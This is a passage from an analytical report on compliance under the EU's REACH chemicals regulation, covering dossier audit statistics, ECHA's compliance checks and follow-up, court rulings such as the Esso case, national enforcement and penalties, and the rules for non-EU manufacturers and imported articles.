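| Conclusion on the data for an endpoint | Lowest share for any endpoint | Highest share for any endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate: standard data, or a sound adaptation | 19% | 56% |
| Deficient: essential information missing, or amendment needed | 12% | 61% |
| Undecided | 12% | 61% |

The undecided group is large because some assessments would have taken too long, for example when a laboratory had not followed a standard test guideline, and others fell outside the project's scope. Counting undecided data as either sound or deficient would misrepresent what BfR found.

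BfR compared the materials tested in key studies, the studies a dossier mainly relies on for an endpoint, with the registered substances. The two matched in 66% of these studies. Some of the mismatches may be read-across, which is not a mistake if the company has justified it.

### Why endpoint rates and dossier rates differ

BfR's percentages refer to endpoints, while ECHA's refer to dossiers. A dossier covers many endpoints and is deficient if any one of them is, so the deficiency rate is usually higher for dossiers.

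If each of eight endpoints failed 12% of the time, and failures were independent of one another, the share of dossiers with at least one gap would be

*1 − 0.88⁸ = 64%*

The failures are probably not independent, because a careless company is likely to get several endpoints wrong. This concentrates the gaps in fewer dossiers. In the extreme case, the same 12% of dossiers would fail on every endpoint, and the share of dossiers with at least one failure would also be 12%.

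The same arithmetic may partly explain why low-volume dossiers did better in ECHA's checks. If each endpoint has a 12% chance of failure, 32% of dossiers with three endpoints would have a gap, compared with 64% of those with eight. A small importer may therefore have a better compliance record than a large manufacturer because it has to submit less data.

BfR's results support a firmer conclusion that does not assume the endpoints are independent. BfR assessed each endpoint in all 1,814 dossiers and found the data for one endpoint deficient in 61% of them. At least 61% of the dossiers therefore had a deficiency, even if every undecided case turned out to be sound. For one endpoint, only 19% of the data were clearly adequate, so BfR could not have confirmed more than 19% of the dossiers as adequate on all eight endpoints.

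That minimum of 61% is close to the 69% ECHA found at 1,000 tonnes and more, so selection may have inflated ECHA's rate for this band less than one would expect. But the comparison is loose, because BfR counted data that needed only an amendment, while ECHA counts gaps severe enough for a formal request.

### How official statements have confused the figures

BfR later extended its work to the 100 to 1,000 tonne band. The *REACH Evaluation Joint Action Plan*, which ECHA and the European Commission published in June 2019, cites a combined result for 3,800 dossiers, of which one third met the information requirements, one third probably did not, and the rest were unclear.

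The plan places all 3,800 dossiers above 1,000 tonnes, but the register had only 2,495 substances in this band, so the total probably includes the later work on the lower band. The thirds also look more like averages over endpoints than a count of dossiers. At least 1,100 of the 1,814 high-volume dossiers had a deficiency. If only a third of all 3,800 did, fewer than 200 of the other 2,000 or so dossiers could have been deficient.

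Later statements were even less faithful to the audit. The European Commission's *Commission proposes to improve the compliance of chemical registration dossiers* (2019) reports that about one third of the dossiers checked by ECHA had failed to meet the requirements, although ECHA's own total was more than two thirds. Two years later, a European Commission paper (2021) said that about a third of all registration dossiers were "fully compliant", which would leave about two thirds non-compliant. Both statements probably draw on the thirds reported by BfR, which described neither ECHA's checks nor the register as a whole.

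The 2021 paper also gives an average compliance rate of 82% over ten years for REACH and the EU's law on chemical labelling. This figure summarises national inspections, which number more than 67,000 a year under REACH alone. With so many inspections, inspectors mostly check things that are quicker to verify than a toxicology file, such as whether a product comes with a safety data sheet. The European Commission added that targeted inspection projects had found lower compliance in recent years, as one would expect when inspectors go where they suspect problems.

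### Poor paperwork and missing science

Minor and serious faults count equally in a tally of deficiencies. In a fictional example, two companies each have one deficiency, for the 90-day rat study. The first has a sound study but forgot to state the purity of the test material in its dossier. It can copy the figure from the full report in an afternoon. The second never ran the study and relied on read-across from another chemical, without data comparing the two. Nobody knows what its product does after three months of exposure, and a new study may take years.

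An ECHA official named Hoffstadt described both kinds of fault to cosmetics consultants in November 2019. According to CosmeticsDesign-Europe's *European Chemicals Agency* (2019), the main problems were missing supporting studies, insufficient documentation, and approaches without a justified hypothesis.

The requests in ECHA's decisions give a rough idea of the balance. By the end of 2017, ECHA had made 2,586 requests after compliance checks:

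| Subject of the request | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards to human health | 955 | 37% |
| Toxicity to wildlife and fate in the environment | 662 | 26% |
| Identity of the substance | 420 | 16% |
| Quality of the chemical safety report | 367 | 14% |
| Physical and chemical properties | 178 | 7% |

Requests about a substance's identity are often easy to satisfy. In 22 cases in 2017, companies cleared up such problems after an informal call from ECHA. But an unclear identity can also be the most serious fault in a dossier, because ECHA cannot tell whether any of the studies apply without knowing what the substance is. In such cases, ECHA issues a decision on identity first and leaves the rest of the dossier for later.

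About 63% of the requests concerned health and environmental hazards, where a company is more likely to need a new test. Even there, some companies could have answered by properly documenting an existing study or writing a better justification. The share of gaps that only a new test could fill is therefore probably below 63%, though the more recent focus on long-term studies may have raised it.

When a substance has a data gap, the company cannot know whether its safety advice is right. If nobody has tested a solvent for harm to a fetus, its safety data sheet may leave out a precaution that pregnant workers need, and firms that buy the solvent will pass on the same incomplete advice. A gap does not mean that the substance is dangerous, because the missing study might have found no effect.

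### From 5% to 20%

REACH originally required ECHA to check at least 5% of the dossiers in each tonnage band. Legislators thought these checks and national penalties together would be enough to make companies comply. ECHA met the target for the 2010 dossiers at the end of 2013, partly through checks that covered only part of a dossier.

By 2019, ECHA and the Commission had concluded that the 5% rule was not working as intended. Their joint action plan lists several causes. Companies had submitted many more adaptations, and far fewer testing proposals, than officials expected 15 years earlier, partly because legislators had strengthened the provisions against animal testing during the REACH negotiations. Many adaptations lacked a solid scientific justification, and they took longer to assess than standard studies. Companies also had little incentive to update their dossiers and correct faults.

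The plan contains 15 actions and covers 16,500 substances registered in 66,000 dossiers. ECHA would first use software to group all these substances by structure, and staff would then assign the members of each group to one of three pools:

- **Priority for risk management.** The available data already show a concern, so authorities can start work on a classification, restriction or other measure.
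- **Low priority.** Existing rules are sufficient, or the data indicate little concern at present.
- **Priority for more data.** Gaps prevent ECHA from deciding whether the substance belongs in either of the other pools.

ECHA planned to concentrate its compliance checks on the pool of substances that needed more data. It expected this pool to include 35 to 40% of the substances above 100 tonnes and 20% of those below. These forecasts covered all substances in the register, so selection affects them less than it affects the results of its compliance checks. They include only data gaps that stop the authorities from reaching a decision, which is a narrower category than non-compliance. The plan does not aim to make every dossier compliant, so a substance can stay in the low-priority pool without a required study if the rest of the evidence is reassuring enough.

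ECHA estimated from these forecasts that it would check 20% of the dossiers in each band, covering about 30% of all substances. National representatives agreed unanimously in September 2019 to make 20% the legal minimum. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2020/507* (2020) set deadlines of the end of 2023 for dossiers at 100 tonnes or more and the end of 2027 for those below. The Commission called 20% "realistic" given ECHA's resources. Neither institution expected extra staff, so ECHA had to move people from its other work under REACH and the labelling law.

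### Checks since 2018

ECHA announced in February 2024 that it had met the target. According to JD Supra, ECHA had checked about 15,000 registrations by the end of 2023, or 21% of the total. It had checked about 30% of those at 100 tonnes or more, so the share below 100 tonnes must have been under 21%. Four years then remained before the second deadline.

| Year | Compliance checks | Registrations covered | Substances |
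|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 301 | over 1,750 | 274 |
| 2024 | 313 | almost 2,000 | 272 |
| 2025 | 214 | nearly 1,200 | 196 |

The 2024 figures come from JD Supra and the 2025 figures from CIRS Group, which puts the total since 2009 at 16,100 registrations, or 23.5%.

Reported coverage rose from 4.6% at the end of 2017 to 21% at the end of 2023, but much of this growth comes from a change in counting. In 2017 ECHA counted its 222 checks as 222 dossiers. In 2023 it made about a third more checks but counted nearly eight times as many registrations, because it now included the members of each joint registration. The new method is reasonable, because ECHA has addressed its decisions to all members since 2019, but comparing the two percentages greatly overstates the increase in ECHA's work.

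The number of substances checked is a better guide than the number of dossiers to how much of the evidence ECHA has read. CIRS Group puts it at 2,380, about 14% of the 16,500 substances in the action plan. A year earlier, JD Supra put it at 3,200, or about 19%. A cumulative total should not fall, so the two counts must use different definitions. By either count, ECHA is well short of the 30% it forecast for 2027, although it has already checked more than 20% of dossiers overall. ECHA can meet a dossier target with fewer checks by choosing substances that have many registrants.

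ECHA made 214 compliance checks in 2025 and adopted 208 compliance-check decisions, but the ratio of the two, 97%, is not the share of dossiers that failed, because a decision often comes a year or more after the check. In 2017, for example, ECHA began with 185 draft decisions left over from 2016 and added 151 new ones. It adopted 139 decisions, dropped 38 drafts, and carried 159 into the next year, so many of the 139 decisions came from earlier checks. JD Supra also reports 208 decisions for 2024, so one of the two figures may be an error.

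### How industry responded

The Food Packaging Forum reports that the European Chemical Industry Council (Cefic), the main trade association, responded in April 2019 to ECHA's findings on data quality, which Cefic said concerned "some" dossiers. Cefic then launched an action plan for member companies to review their dossiers and correct them where necessary. CHEManager's *CEFIC Launches Action Plan on REACH Dossiers* reports that the plan was to run from 2019 to 2026, starting with a year of preparation, and that Cefic promised annual progress reports.

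In the first year 165 companies joined, and between June and December they updated more than 1,700 dossiers, according to the Food Packaging Forum. Cefic said this represented 60 to 70% of the substances registered above 100 tonnes and almost 75% of those above 1,000 tonnes. Those shares must refer to everything the participating companies sell, because 1,700 dossiers could not cover so many substances. Most of the first year's work went into deciding which dossiers to re-examine.

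The number of updates is weak evidence of better data. Companies update their dossiers when they change their address or tonnage as well as when they add a study. ECHA was already receiving about 15,000 updates a year, a rate that would have produced about 8,750 in the same seven months. To judge the plan, we would need to know how many of the 1,700 updates filled a gap that ECHA would otherwise have found. Cefic's members had a good reason to fill such gaps, because a company that corrects its dossier early can choose its own testing strategy and may avoid a formal decision.

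### ECHA's 2026 report on data quality

In June 2026, ECHA published its five-year report on how REACH and the labelling law worked from 2021 to 2025. The announcement of the report, which Certifico (2026) reproduces, lists the availability and quality of data and companies' failure to update registrations on time among the remaining challenges. ECHA's *Five years on* (2026), a shorter notice, reports that dossier quality has improved but that many substances still await full evaluation.

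Summaries of the report differ in emphasis. The European Outdoor Group's *ECHA*, written for makers of outdoor clothing and equipment, describes company data as incomplete "in some cases". CIRS Group, a consultancy that sells compliance services, describes substantial non-compliance in many dossiers. It also reports a severe lack of toxicity data on nanoforms (versions of a substance made of extremely small particles) and says most companies registering them had not met their obligations.

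According to CIRS Group, ECHA evaluated more than 10,000 dossiers in the five years and issued 1,198 decisions with 6,693 requests for information. Dividing decisions by dossiers gives 12%, which understates the share that failed because one decision can cover a whole joint registration and the dossier count includes its members. The decisions averaged 5.6 requests each, slightly more than the five in 2017, but ECHA has chosen dossiers with suspected gaps throughout.

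These figures can't confirm that quality has improved, because ECHA has never measured the same kind of random sample twice. The drop in updates gives some reason to doubt that it has. CIRS Group reports 45,189 updates over the five years, or about 9,000 a year, compared with the 15,000 a year that ECHA reported in 2019. Some of the drop may reflect the end of the registration deadlines. But updates fell while Cefic's members were supposed to be reviewing their dossiers and ECHA was sending more than a thousand data requests a year.

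## From a data gap to enforcement

When ECHA finds that a REACH dossier lacks required data, the company usually has several years to supply them and can keep selling the chemical in the meantime. Most companies eventually supply the data. If one does not, ECHA cannot cancel its registration for that reason and has to rely on the authorities of the company's Member State.

### One dossier, step by step

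Suppose a company in Lyon makes 300 tonnes of a solvent a year. It has used a weak read-across instead of the 90-day rat study and the prenatal toxicity study, and ECHA selects its dossier for a compliance check. The legal time limits in this table come from REACH and ECHA's internal procedure. The other durations come from ECHA's statistics and real cases.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| ECHA examines the dossier and drafts a decision (Article 41) | Up to 12 months |
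| The company comments on the draft (Article 50) | 30 days |
| Member States propose changes (Article 51) | 30 days |
| If any do, the company comments again and a committee of Member States seeks unanimity | 30 days for comments, then up to 60 days in committee |
| If the committee fails to agree, the European Commission decides | Several years in some cases |
| The company may appeal | Three months to file; the Board of Appeal ruled 16 and 19 months after the disputed decision in two cases |
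| The company obtains the data and updates its dossier | Two to three years on average |
| ECHA evaluates the reply (Article 42) | No legal limit; 12 to 18 months in three disputed cases |
| If the data are still missing, the Member State takes enforcement action | No EU limit; often more than a year |

The company in Lyon can use its first 30 days to comment in writing and discuss the science informally with ECHA. In 2017, 65% of companies that received a draft after a compliance check sent comments.

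The comment and committee periods add up to about five months, but the backlog ECHA reported for 2017 implies that a draft spent about a year in this stage. If ECHA also takes its full 12 months to write the draft, the studies on the solvent will arrive four or five years after the check began, and the company will have sold 1,200 to 1,500 tonnes by then.

That timetable applies only if nobody objects. If the Member States disagree, the case goes to the European Commission, which can add years. In 2017 ECHA closed 73 testing-proposal cases that it had referred to the Commission between 2012 and 2014.

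An appeal also adds time because, as ECHA explains in a decision letter, the company need not comply while the Board of Appeal considers the case. A company can also go to the EU courts. In October 2019, after a compliance check, the Commission issued a decision on dimethyl ether, a gas used in spray cans. Four companies challenged it, according to a judgment on the legal database BAILII. The General Court dismissed their case in 2023, and their further appeal kept the dispute going until 2025.

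Some of this delay comes from following a fair procedure. Fasey and Bolzonello describe how the Board of Appeal has made ECHA hear companies properly when a draft changes late, consider some new information, and write decisions that companies can understand. A new animal study costs money and kills animals, so it matters that ECHA orders the right one.

### What companies send back

After the deadline, ECHA checks whether the updated dossier contains the information it requested. In 2017 it reached conclusions on 756 endpoints, some of them gaps found in compliance checks and others tests that companies had proposed. It found that 639, or 85%, now met the requirements. Companies had supplied the requested data for 585 and an acceptable adaptation for the other 54.

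The results varied by subject. Companies corrected 62 of 66 faults in chemical safety reports, where corrections are mostly desk work. They met 142 of 164 requests for information on prenatal toxicity, but only 44 of 59 on long-term toxicity to aquatic life.

ECHA also counts cases, each covering one decision and possibly several endpoints. Its 2017 figures imply that it followed up 295 decisions for the first time that year. Companies had complied with 241 of them (82%) by the deadline. ECHA started a new decision in eight cases. In the other 46, it sent the Member State a statement of non-compliance, a notice that the company had not supplied the required data.

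The new data were often important. ECHA closed 272 cases in 2017 because the company had met the requirements, and in 35 of them, about one in eight, the results made the substance a possible candidate for an official EU hazard classification. In those 35 cases, workers and customers may have gone without a warning while the company, ECHA and the Member States worked through the procedure.

### Why 85% and 70% are hard to compare

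More recent figures look worse. JD Supra reports that in 2024 ECHA finished following up its data requests on 241 substances. Companies had provided the data in about 70% of cases, and ECHA referred the other 30% to Member States for enforcement. ECHA gave identical figures for 2025, so it is unclear which year they describe.

The older figure of 85% counts endpoints and the newer figure of 70% counts substances, so the fall does not show that companies have become less cooperative. A company that delivers four of five requested studies has an 80% success rate by endpoint, but its substance counts as a failure. If a decision contains five requests and companies meet each one 93% of the time, independently of the others, they will meet all five 70% of the time.

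The closest figure from 2017 is the 82% of decisions that companies met by the deadline. The drop from 82% to 70% may reflect worse compliance, but the requests had also become harder. Many of the decisions that ECHA followed up in 2017 came from its earlier, narrower checks. The 2017 figure also includes decisions on testing proposals, where the company had offered to do the tests, and it was 80% for compliance-check decisions alone.

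### Who decides that a reply is inadequate

A company can respond to ECHA's request for a study by arguing that the study is unnecessary instead of sending it. For years, it was unclear who decided whether that argument was good enough and what procedure they had to follow. The EU courts settled this in a dispute over a rabbit study.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber) of 21 January 2021* (2021) describes how ECHA checked a dossier from Esso Raffinage, a French company. The check began on 9 July 2010. In November 2012, ECHA gave Esso one year to supply several items, including a prenatal toxicity study in rabbits. On the day of the deadline, Esso sent documents that it presented as an alternative to the study.

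Almost 17 months later, in April 2015, ECHA wrote to the French environment ministry that the alternative was inadequate and that Esso had breached REACH. It asked the ministry to enforce the decision. Esso went to court to have this statement of non-compliance annulled.

The General Court of the European Union (2018) ruled for Esso. It held that the letter contained a new and final assessment of Esso's evidence, with legal consequences for the company. ECHA should therefore have adopted it as a formal decision, after giving Esso and the Member States the chance to comment under Articles 50 and 51.

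Germany appealed, with support from France and the Netherlands. It argued that ECHA's letter was only advice, and that the French authorities should decide its consequences. It also argued that ECHA should not have to assess an alternative to a specific animal study it had requested, because the extra procedure would keep potentially dangerous substances on the market for longer.

The Court of Justice rejected both arguments in January 2021. ECHA alone decides whether a reply meets the requirements, and its finding binds the national authority, which can choose only the type and size of the penalty. ECHA must also assess any alternative that a company sends, because REACH allows animal tests only as a last resort. But the original order remains in force during that assessment, so if the alternative proves inadequate, the company has missed its deadline.

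ECHA had asked the court to dismiss Germany's appeal, even though the judgment under appeal had annulled ECHA's own letter. The letter stayed annulled, but ECHA gained a clear ruling that national authorities cannot overrule its scientific assessment. The litigation ended ten and a half years after ECHA opened the check, and neither court had decided whether Esso needed to do the rabbit study.

### How the ruling changed the follow-up

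ECHA's response now depends on what a company sends. If the company sends no relevant information, ECHA informs the Member State in a short notice of "failure to respond", which has largely replaced the statement of non-compliance. If the company sends relevant information but concerns remain, ECHA may draft a new decision, which restarts the comment periods.

A company that wants to gain time therefore has a reason to send a plausible but weak adaptation. Polynt, the Italian firm that twice used read-across in place of a 90-day study, shows how long a rejection can take. ECHA told the firm by letter that its second attempt was inadequate, sent a draft decision five months later, in July 2019, and formally rejected the attempt 16 months after the letter. This suggests that Germany's concern about delay was reasonable.

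The law contains some protection against abuse. Fasey and Bolzonello note that the General Court made an exception for manifestly unreasonable replies. They also read its judgment as allowing penalties for the whole period since the original deadline, and possibly since the company first registered. If a national authority charged Polynt for every month since January 2019, the company would gain time from the extra procedure but save no money. Penalties deter abuse only if authorities calculate them that way.

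### What happens in the Member States

By the end of 2017, ECHA had sent Member States 207 statements of non-compliance. It reports how many were still open, grouped by the year it sent them.

| Year sent | Statements | Open at the end of 2017 | Share open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 2013 | 32 | 2 | 6% |
| 2014 | 44 | 4 | 9% |
| 2015 | 42 | 9 | 21% |
| 2016 | 33 | 18 | 55% |
| 2017 | 46 | 35 | 76% |

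The open cases add up to 69, although ECHA's text gives a total of 76. Either way, the pattern is fairly reassuring. About half of the cases seem to take more than a year to resolve, but only seven of the 86 statements from 2012 to 2014 were still open by the end of 2017. ECHA wrote that its cooperation with national authorities had generally worked well. *Enforcement authorities to focus on evaluation decisions*, a notice on the news site Chemycal, goes further and says inspectors had enforced ECHA's decisions effectively since 2013.

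The number of cases has probably grown since then. Thirty per cent of 241 substances is about 72, compared with 46 statements in all of 2017, though one figure counts substances and the other counts statements. Because ECHA now addresses its decisions to every registrant that lacks the data, a solvent with registrants in nine countries may also require action from nine national authorities. The Food Packaging Forum's *ECHA to prioritize REACH enforcement* (2019) reports that ECHA asked national authorities that year to prioritize these cases because it expected to make more decisions.

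ECHA is struggling to keep up with the replies. CIRS Group lists a follow-up backlog among the problems in ECHA's review of 2021 to 2025. In 2025 ECHA finished follow-up on 180 compliance-check decisions, short of its target of 200, and adopted 208 new ones. It reported that every failure to respond was passed on "without delay", but this claim does not cover the time a dossier waits before ECHA evaluates the reply.

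### Penalties and missing records

Article 126 of REACH requires each Member State to set penalties that are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". It gives no minimum or maximum, so the penalty for ignoring the same ECHA decision depends on where the company is based.

It is much harder to find out what companies have paid in fines. ECHA's evaluation report for 2017 records that companies supplied the missing data in 31 cases after national authorities became involved. It does not record whether the authorities sent a reminder, threatened a fine or imposed one, which would affect a company's decision to meet its next deadline very differently. In 2019, the network of national enforcement authorities was only starting a pilot in which countries could volunteer annual reports on their enforcement work.

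The names of offenders can be hard to obtain too. ClientEarth's *Catch them cause you can* accuses ECHA and several Member States of withholding information about enforcement, and says that authorities argue at length to keep companies' names secret. It covers breaches of the authorisation rules. Authorities may be more open about missing registration data, but ClientEarth's experience gives little reason to expect it.

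In 2019 the German environmental group BUND published a list of companies that it linked to deficient registrations. Such publicity can put pressure on a large company that sells to consumers, even if no authority fines it. It can also be unfair, because a listed company may have relied on a lead registrant's faulty file or may have corrected the gap since the audit that found it.

In *Revocation of registration numbers subject to a transparent legal process*, the industry association Cefic asks that any new power to cancel registrations distinguish intentional violations by repeat offenders from administrative errors and delays. The distinction is reasonable, but a company that repeatedly submits weak adaptations can look much like one that is honestly mistaken, and an inspector would need ECHA's scientific assessment to tell them apart.

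### What can take a substance off the market

ECHA told Member States that current law does not let it revoke the registration of a company that ignores a final evaluation decision, according to Chemycal's *Revocation of the REACH Registration Decisions*. CIRS's *ECHA is to Improve the Compliance of Registration Dossiers* likewise explains that the agency cannot end market access because of a compliance check. ECHA does withdraw registrations for other reasons.

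ECHA issued 206 decisions invalidating or revoking registrations in 2025. It mentions companies that stopped making the substance, companies that no longer existed, and EU sanctions as reasons, but does not say how many decisions fell under each. ECHA has also withdrawn registrations when a repeated completeness check found required information missing. It withdrew two registrations from one company for this reason after its 2016 campaign.

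The largest withdrawal followed Brexit. In January 2021, EcoMundo's *Brexit* (2021) reported that ECHA would revoke about 2,900 registrations that British companies had not transferred to firms in the EU. These were a fifth of all British registrations, and some covered substances that nobody else had registered, so those substances could no longer be sold in the EU. ECHA can evidently cancel registrations in large numbers when it has legal grounds.

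A company can also end a case by ceasing to manufacture or import the substance. Under Article 50(3), if a registrant does this after receiving a draft decision, ECHA invalidates the registration and asks for no further data. Since April 2020, ECHA has invalidated the registration as soon as the company reports that it has stopped, without asking for confirmation, according to a notice reproduced by APA Engineering (2020).

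In one such case, a company told ECHA on 15 May 2024 that it had stopped. ECHA replied that the registration was invalid from that day and that it had ended the evaluation. The company could still sell whatever it had made or imported before then.

If a product is no longer worth the cost of testing, this exit saves money and spares animals. But people who worked with the substance for years may never learn what the missing study would have shown, unless another registrant has to provide it. The exit did not help Polynt, because it stopped production only after missing the deadline in a final decision. The company took the case to the General Court, which ruled in 2024 (judgment on BAILII), about ten years after the original registration.

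Enforcement is then left to the national authorities, which have a strong legal basis for stopping sales because the Court of Justice described compliance with the registration requirements as a precondition for continuing to make or sell a substance. ECHA wrote to the French ministry that Esso's dossier did not comply with Article 5, the "no data, no market" rule, but Esso's registration did not lapse as a result. A substance can therefore be in breach of the rule and still have a valid registration number, and it stays on sale unless a national authority acts. ECHA's statistics do not show how often national authorities have ordered companies to stop making or selling a substance.

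### Does delay pay?

The follow-up figures support a favourable view of the system, as few companies seem to refuse outright to comply. In 2017 companies met 82% of decisions on time, and ECHA sent a statement of non-compliance in 16% of cases. Of the cases that received a statement between 2012 and 2014, 92% had been resolved by the end of 2017. If the 2017 cases were resolved at the same rate, only about 1% of ECHA's decisions would remain unresolved after several years.

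But these figures cover only the gaps that ECHA looked for and found, and they don't measure what a company gains while a case is open. For a rough estimate, suppose the company in Lyon earns €600,000 a year from the solvent and its two missing studies would cost €300,000. If it can borrow at 5%, postponing the studies saves it €15,000 a year in interest.

The larger gain comes from postponing results that could reduce profit. Suppose there is a 13% chance, about the share ECHA found in 2017, that the results will lead to an official hazard classification, and that the classification would halve the profit. Each year of delay is then worth another €39,000 on average. The total gain is €54,000 a year, so an annual penalty of that size would remove the incentive to delay, provided the company was certain to pay it.

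If the company's own toxicologists put the chance of a problem at 50%, the gain from delay rises to €165,000 a year. Delay is therefore most profitable for the substances on which the missing data matter most. A flat fine large enough to deter delay in an ordinary case would be too small for these substances.

Companies have other reasons to comply. A large manufacturer deals with the same inspectors over hundreds of products, its customers may ask about open cases, and it may face lawsuits if it turns out to have avoided a test. These pressures may explain why so many companies deliver their studies even though ECHA cannot take away their registrations. They are weaker for a small importer with a single product.

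Evidence up to 2017 suggests that the system corrects most of the gaps it finds, but so slowly that a company with something to hide can profit from the delay. Whether it does depends on national penalties. To judge those penalties, researchers would need to know what the authority did after each missed deadline, how much the company paid and how long the substance stayed on sale.

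## Non-EU manufacturers, importers and imported articles

When a factory in Mumbai makes dye for European customers, REACH requires the EU company that imports the dye to register it, not the factory, because the EU cannot inspect or fine the factory. The factory can take over this duty by appointing a representative in the EU. The rules for finished objects are much more lenient, so the same dye can usually enter without a registration if it is already in a shirt.

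### Who registers an import

ECHA's *Guidance on registration* (2021) defines the importer as the company established in the EU that is responsible for physically bringing the goods in. This may not be the company that receives them. In one of ECHA's examples, company A orders 8 tonnes of a substance from company B, a distributor in another EU country. B buys it from a manufacturer outside the EU, which ships it straight to A. The customs papers name A, but B chose the foreign source, so B is the importer and has to register.

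Each importer needs its own registration, even if several belong to the same group. Under Article 8 of REACH, a non-EU company that makes a substance, mixture or article can instead appoint an "only representative" in the EU. The representative takes on all the importers' obligations and must have enough practical experience of handling chemicals to meet them. Non-EU distributors cannot appoint one.

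| | Importer that registers | Only representative | Importer covered by a representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | One registration per substance, for its imports from all suppliers without a representative | A separate registration for each manufacturer it represents | Nothing |
| Tonnage that counts | Its own yearly imports | The manufacturer's yearly exports to all the importers covered | None |
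| Must hold | The study reports or permission to refer to them; for a mixture, the identity and concentration of each substance | The study reports or permission; proof of its appointment; an up-to-date list of customers and quantities; a record of the safety data sheets supplied | Proof of which quantities the representative has registered; enough information for its own safety data sheet |

The main reason to appoint a representative is to keep customers. *Only Representatives*, a page from the British advice service REACHReady, explains that foreign suppliers often want to be involved to protect their European trade. Without one, a manufacturer with 20 importers would depend on 20 separate registrations, and any of those importers might buy from an EU producer instead.

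A representative also helps protect a manufacturer's recipes. An importer that registers the substances in a paint has to know what they are and how much of each the paint contains. The paint maker may not want to share this with a customer that also buys from its competitors, but it can share it with a representative. The protection is incomplete because ECHA expects importers to know how much of each substance in a mixture the representative's registration covers.

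The arrangement has drawbacks for the manufacturer. It needs its current representative's consent to switch to another, because the transfer starts from that representative's account. It may also have to supply more data, because the representative must register the combined tonnage of all the importers it covers. Ten importers that each buy 9 tonnes of a dye stay in the lowest tonnage band, but a representative covering all ten would have to register 90 tonnes. A manufacturer that wants to avoid the extra studies can leave the importers to register separately.

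National authorities can act against the importer or the representative. According to slides by an association of only representatives, published by ECHA, the authorities have no legal power to enforce REACH against operators outside the EU. If a manufacturer refuses to pay for a study that ECHA has ordered, the representative is in breach, even though it may lack both the money and the product samples to run the study itself. A rule for AI models offered from abroad would also need someone the authorities can act against.

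### The same dye in a drum and in a shirt

REACH defines an article as an object whose shape, surface or design matters more to its function than its chemical composition. ECHA's *Guidance on requirements for substances in articles* (2017) classifies a postcard as an article and a wax crayon as a mixture. A printer cartridge is an article that serves as a container for a mixture, so the importer may have to register the substances in the ink.

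Article 7(1) requires a company to register a substance in its articles only if they contain more than one tonne of it a year in total and the maker intends them to release it. The release must serve a planned additional function. Skin lotion in tights meets this condition because it has to leave the fabric to act on the skin. Dye that washes out of clothes and particles that wear off a tyre do not, because their release serves no purpose.

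Suppose one firm imports 20 tonnes of a dye in drums each year, and another imports the same amount in ten million shirts, each weighing 200 grams and containing 2 grams of the dye. The shirt importer's duties depend on whether the dye is on the Candidate List, the EU's list of substances of very high concern that may later require authorisation.

| | Dye in drums | Dye in shirts, not on the list | Dye in shirts, on the list |
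|---|---|---|---|
| Registration with hazard data | Yes, under Annexes VII and VIII | No | No |
| Chemical safety report | Yes | No | No |
| Notification to ECHA | Not needed | No | Yes, with some exceptions |
| Information for customers | Safety data sheet, if the dye is hazardous | None | At least the name of the substance |

The notification duty in Article 7(2) applies when a listed substance makes up more than 0.1% of an article's weight and the company's articles contain more than a tonne of it a year. The dye makes up 1% of each shirt, so the firm would have to notify ECHA within six months of the listing. The notification includes the firm's name, the substance and its classification, the tonnage range and a brief description of the use, but no studies.

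The shirt importer need not notify ECHA if it can rule out any exposure to the dye, including after people throw the shirts away. It is also exempt if any company has already registered the dye for that use. It can therefore benefit from a registration that a competitor's supplier paid for, and ECHA may not learn how much of the dye arrives in clothes.

Under Article 7(5), ECHA can demand a full registration for a substance in an article, but only if it has grounds to suspect that the article releases the substance and that the release poses a risk. Without data on the substance, that is as hard to show as it was for existing chemicals before REACH.

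Restrictions also apply to imported articles. CARACAL's *Explanatory guide on the restriction on CMRs 1A and 1B in textiles* (2018), endorsed by a group of national authorities that advises the European Commission, covers EU clothing limits for certain substances that cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm. A shirt that exceeds a limit is illegal wherever it was made. But both the restrictions and the Candidate List cover only substances with established hazards, so a dye that nobody has tested can enter the EU in shirts without any duty to test it.

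### Why the 0.1% applies to each component

Until 2015 the Commission and ECHA applied the 0.1% threshold to the whole product, even when it had many parts. France announced in 2011 that it would apply the threshold to each component, and two French retail federations challenged this in court. Germany, Sweden, Denmark, Austria, Belgium and Norway agreed with France, according to the German environment ministry's notice *European judges strengthen right to information about dangerous substances in articles*.

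Several governments used the example of a bicycle. If a 15-kilogram bicycle has plastic grips that weigh 100 grams and contain 10 grams of a listed plasticiser, the plasticiser makes up 10% of the grips but 0.07% of the bicycle. Under the Commission's reading, the importer of the finished bicycle would have had no duty.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled for France in case C-106/14. Its press release, *Articles incorporated as components of a complex product must be notified* (2015), explains that a component that meets the definition of an article remains an article after assembly. An EU bicycle maker has to notify ECHA only about articles it makes or assembles itself, because whoever makes or imports the handlebar grips, for example, is responsible for them. But a company that imports a finished bicycle counts as the importer of every article in it. The court added that importers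 have a duty to notify even when their foreign suppliers make it hard to get the information.

The federations had argued that testing every component would cost too much. *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott delivered on 12 February 2015* (Kokott, 2015), written to advise the court, cites their estimate that testing a whole shoe costs €2,200 to €2,400 and testing all its components costs €22,800. Kokott replied that ECHA's own method for a whole product began by finding the concentration in each component, so the Commission's reading would save importers little if they followed that method, and only companies that estimated the result would see a real saving.

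The ruling affects the duty to inform customers more than the duty to notify ECHA. At 10 grams of the substance per bicycle, a company would have to import more than 100,000 bicycles a year before it had to notify. The Article 33 duty to name the substance to business customers, and to consumers who ask, has no tonnage threshold, so it applies from the first bicycle.

*EU Court of Justice Decides on Complex Articles Under REACH* (2015), a post on the law-firm blog Inside Energy & Environment, predicted that the ruling would have the most impact outside the EU, by pressuring foreign suppliers to track listed substances. ECHA (2015) announced within three weeks that it would change its guidance.

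### What inspectors found in 2024

ECHA's *Enforcement of compliance of imported substances, mixtures and articles* (December 2025) reports on REF-12, a joint project in which national authorities in 29 countries made 2,603 checks on imports during 2024. They checked 1,211 products for registration and found that 408 did not need it, for instance because the company imported less than a tonne a year. Of the other 803, 146 (18%) failed, nearly always because no registration existed.

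| Substances that needed registration | Imported on their own | Imported in mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Registered by the importer | 37% | 38% |
| Registered by an only representative | 56% | 30% |
| Not properly registered | 7% | 32% |

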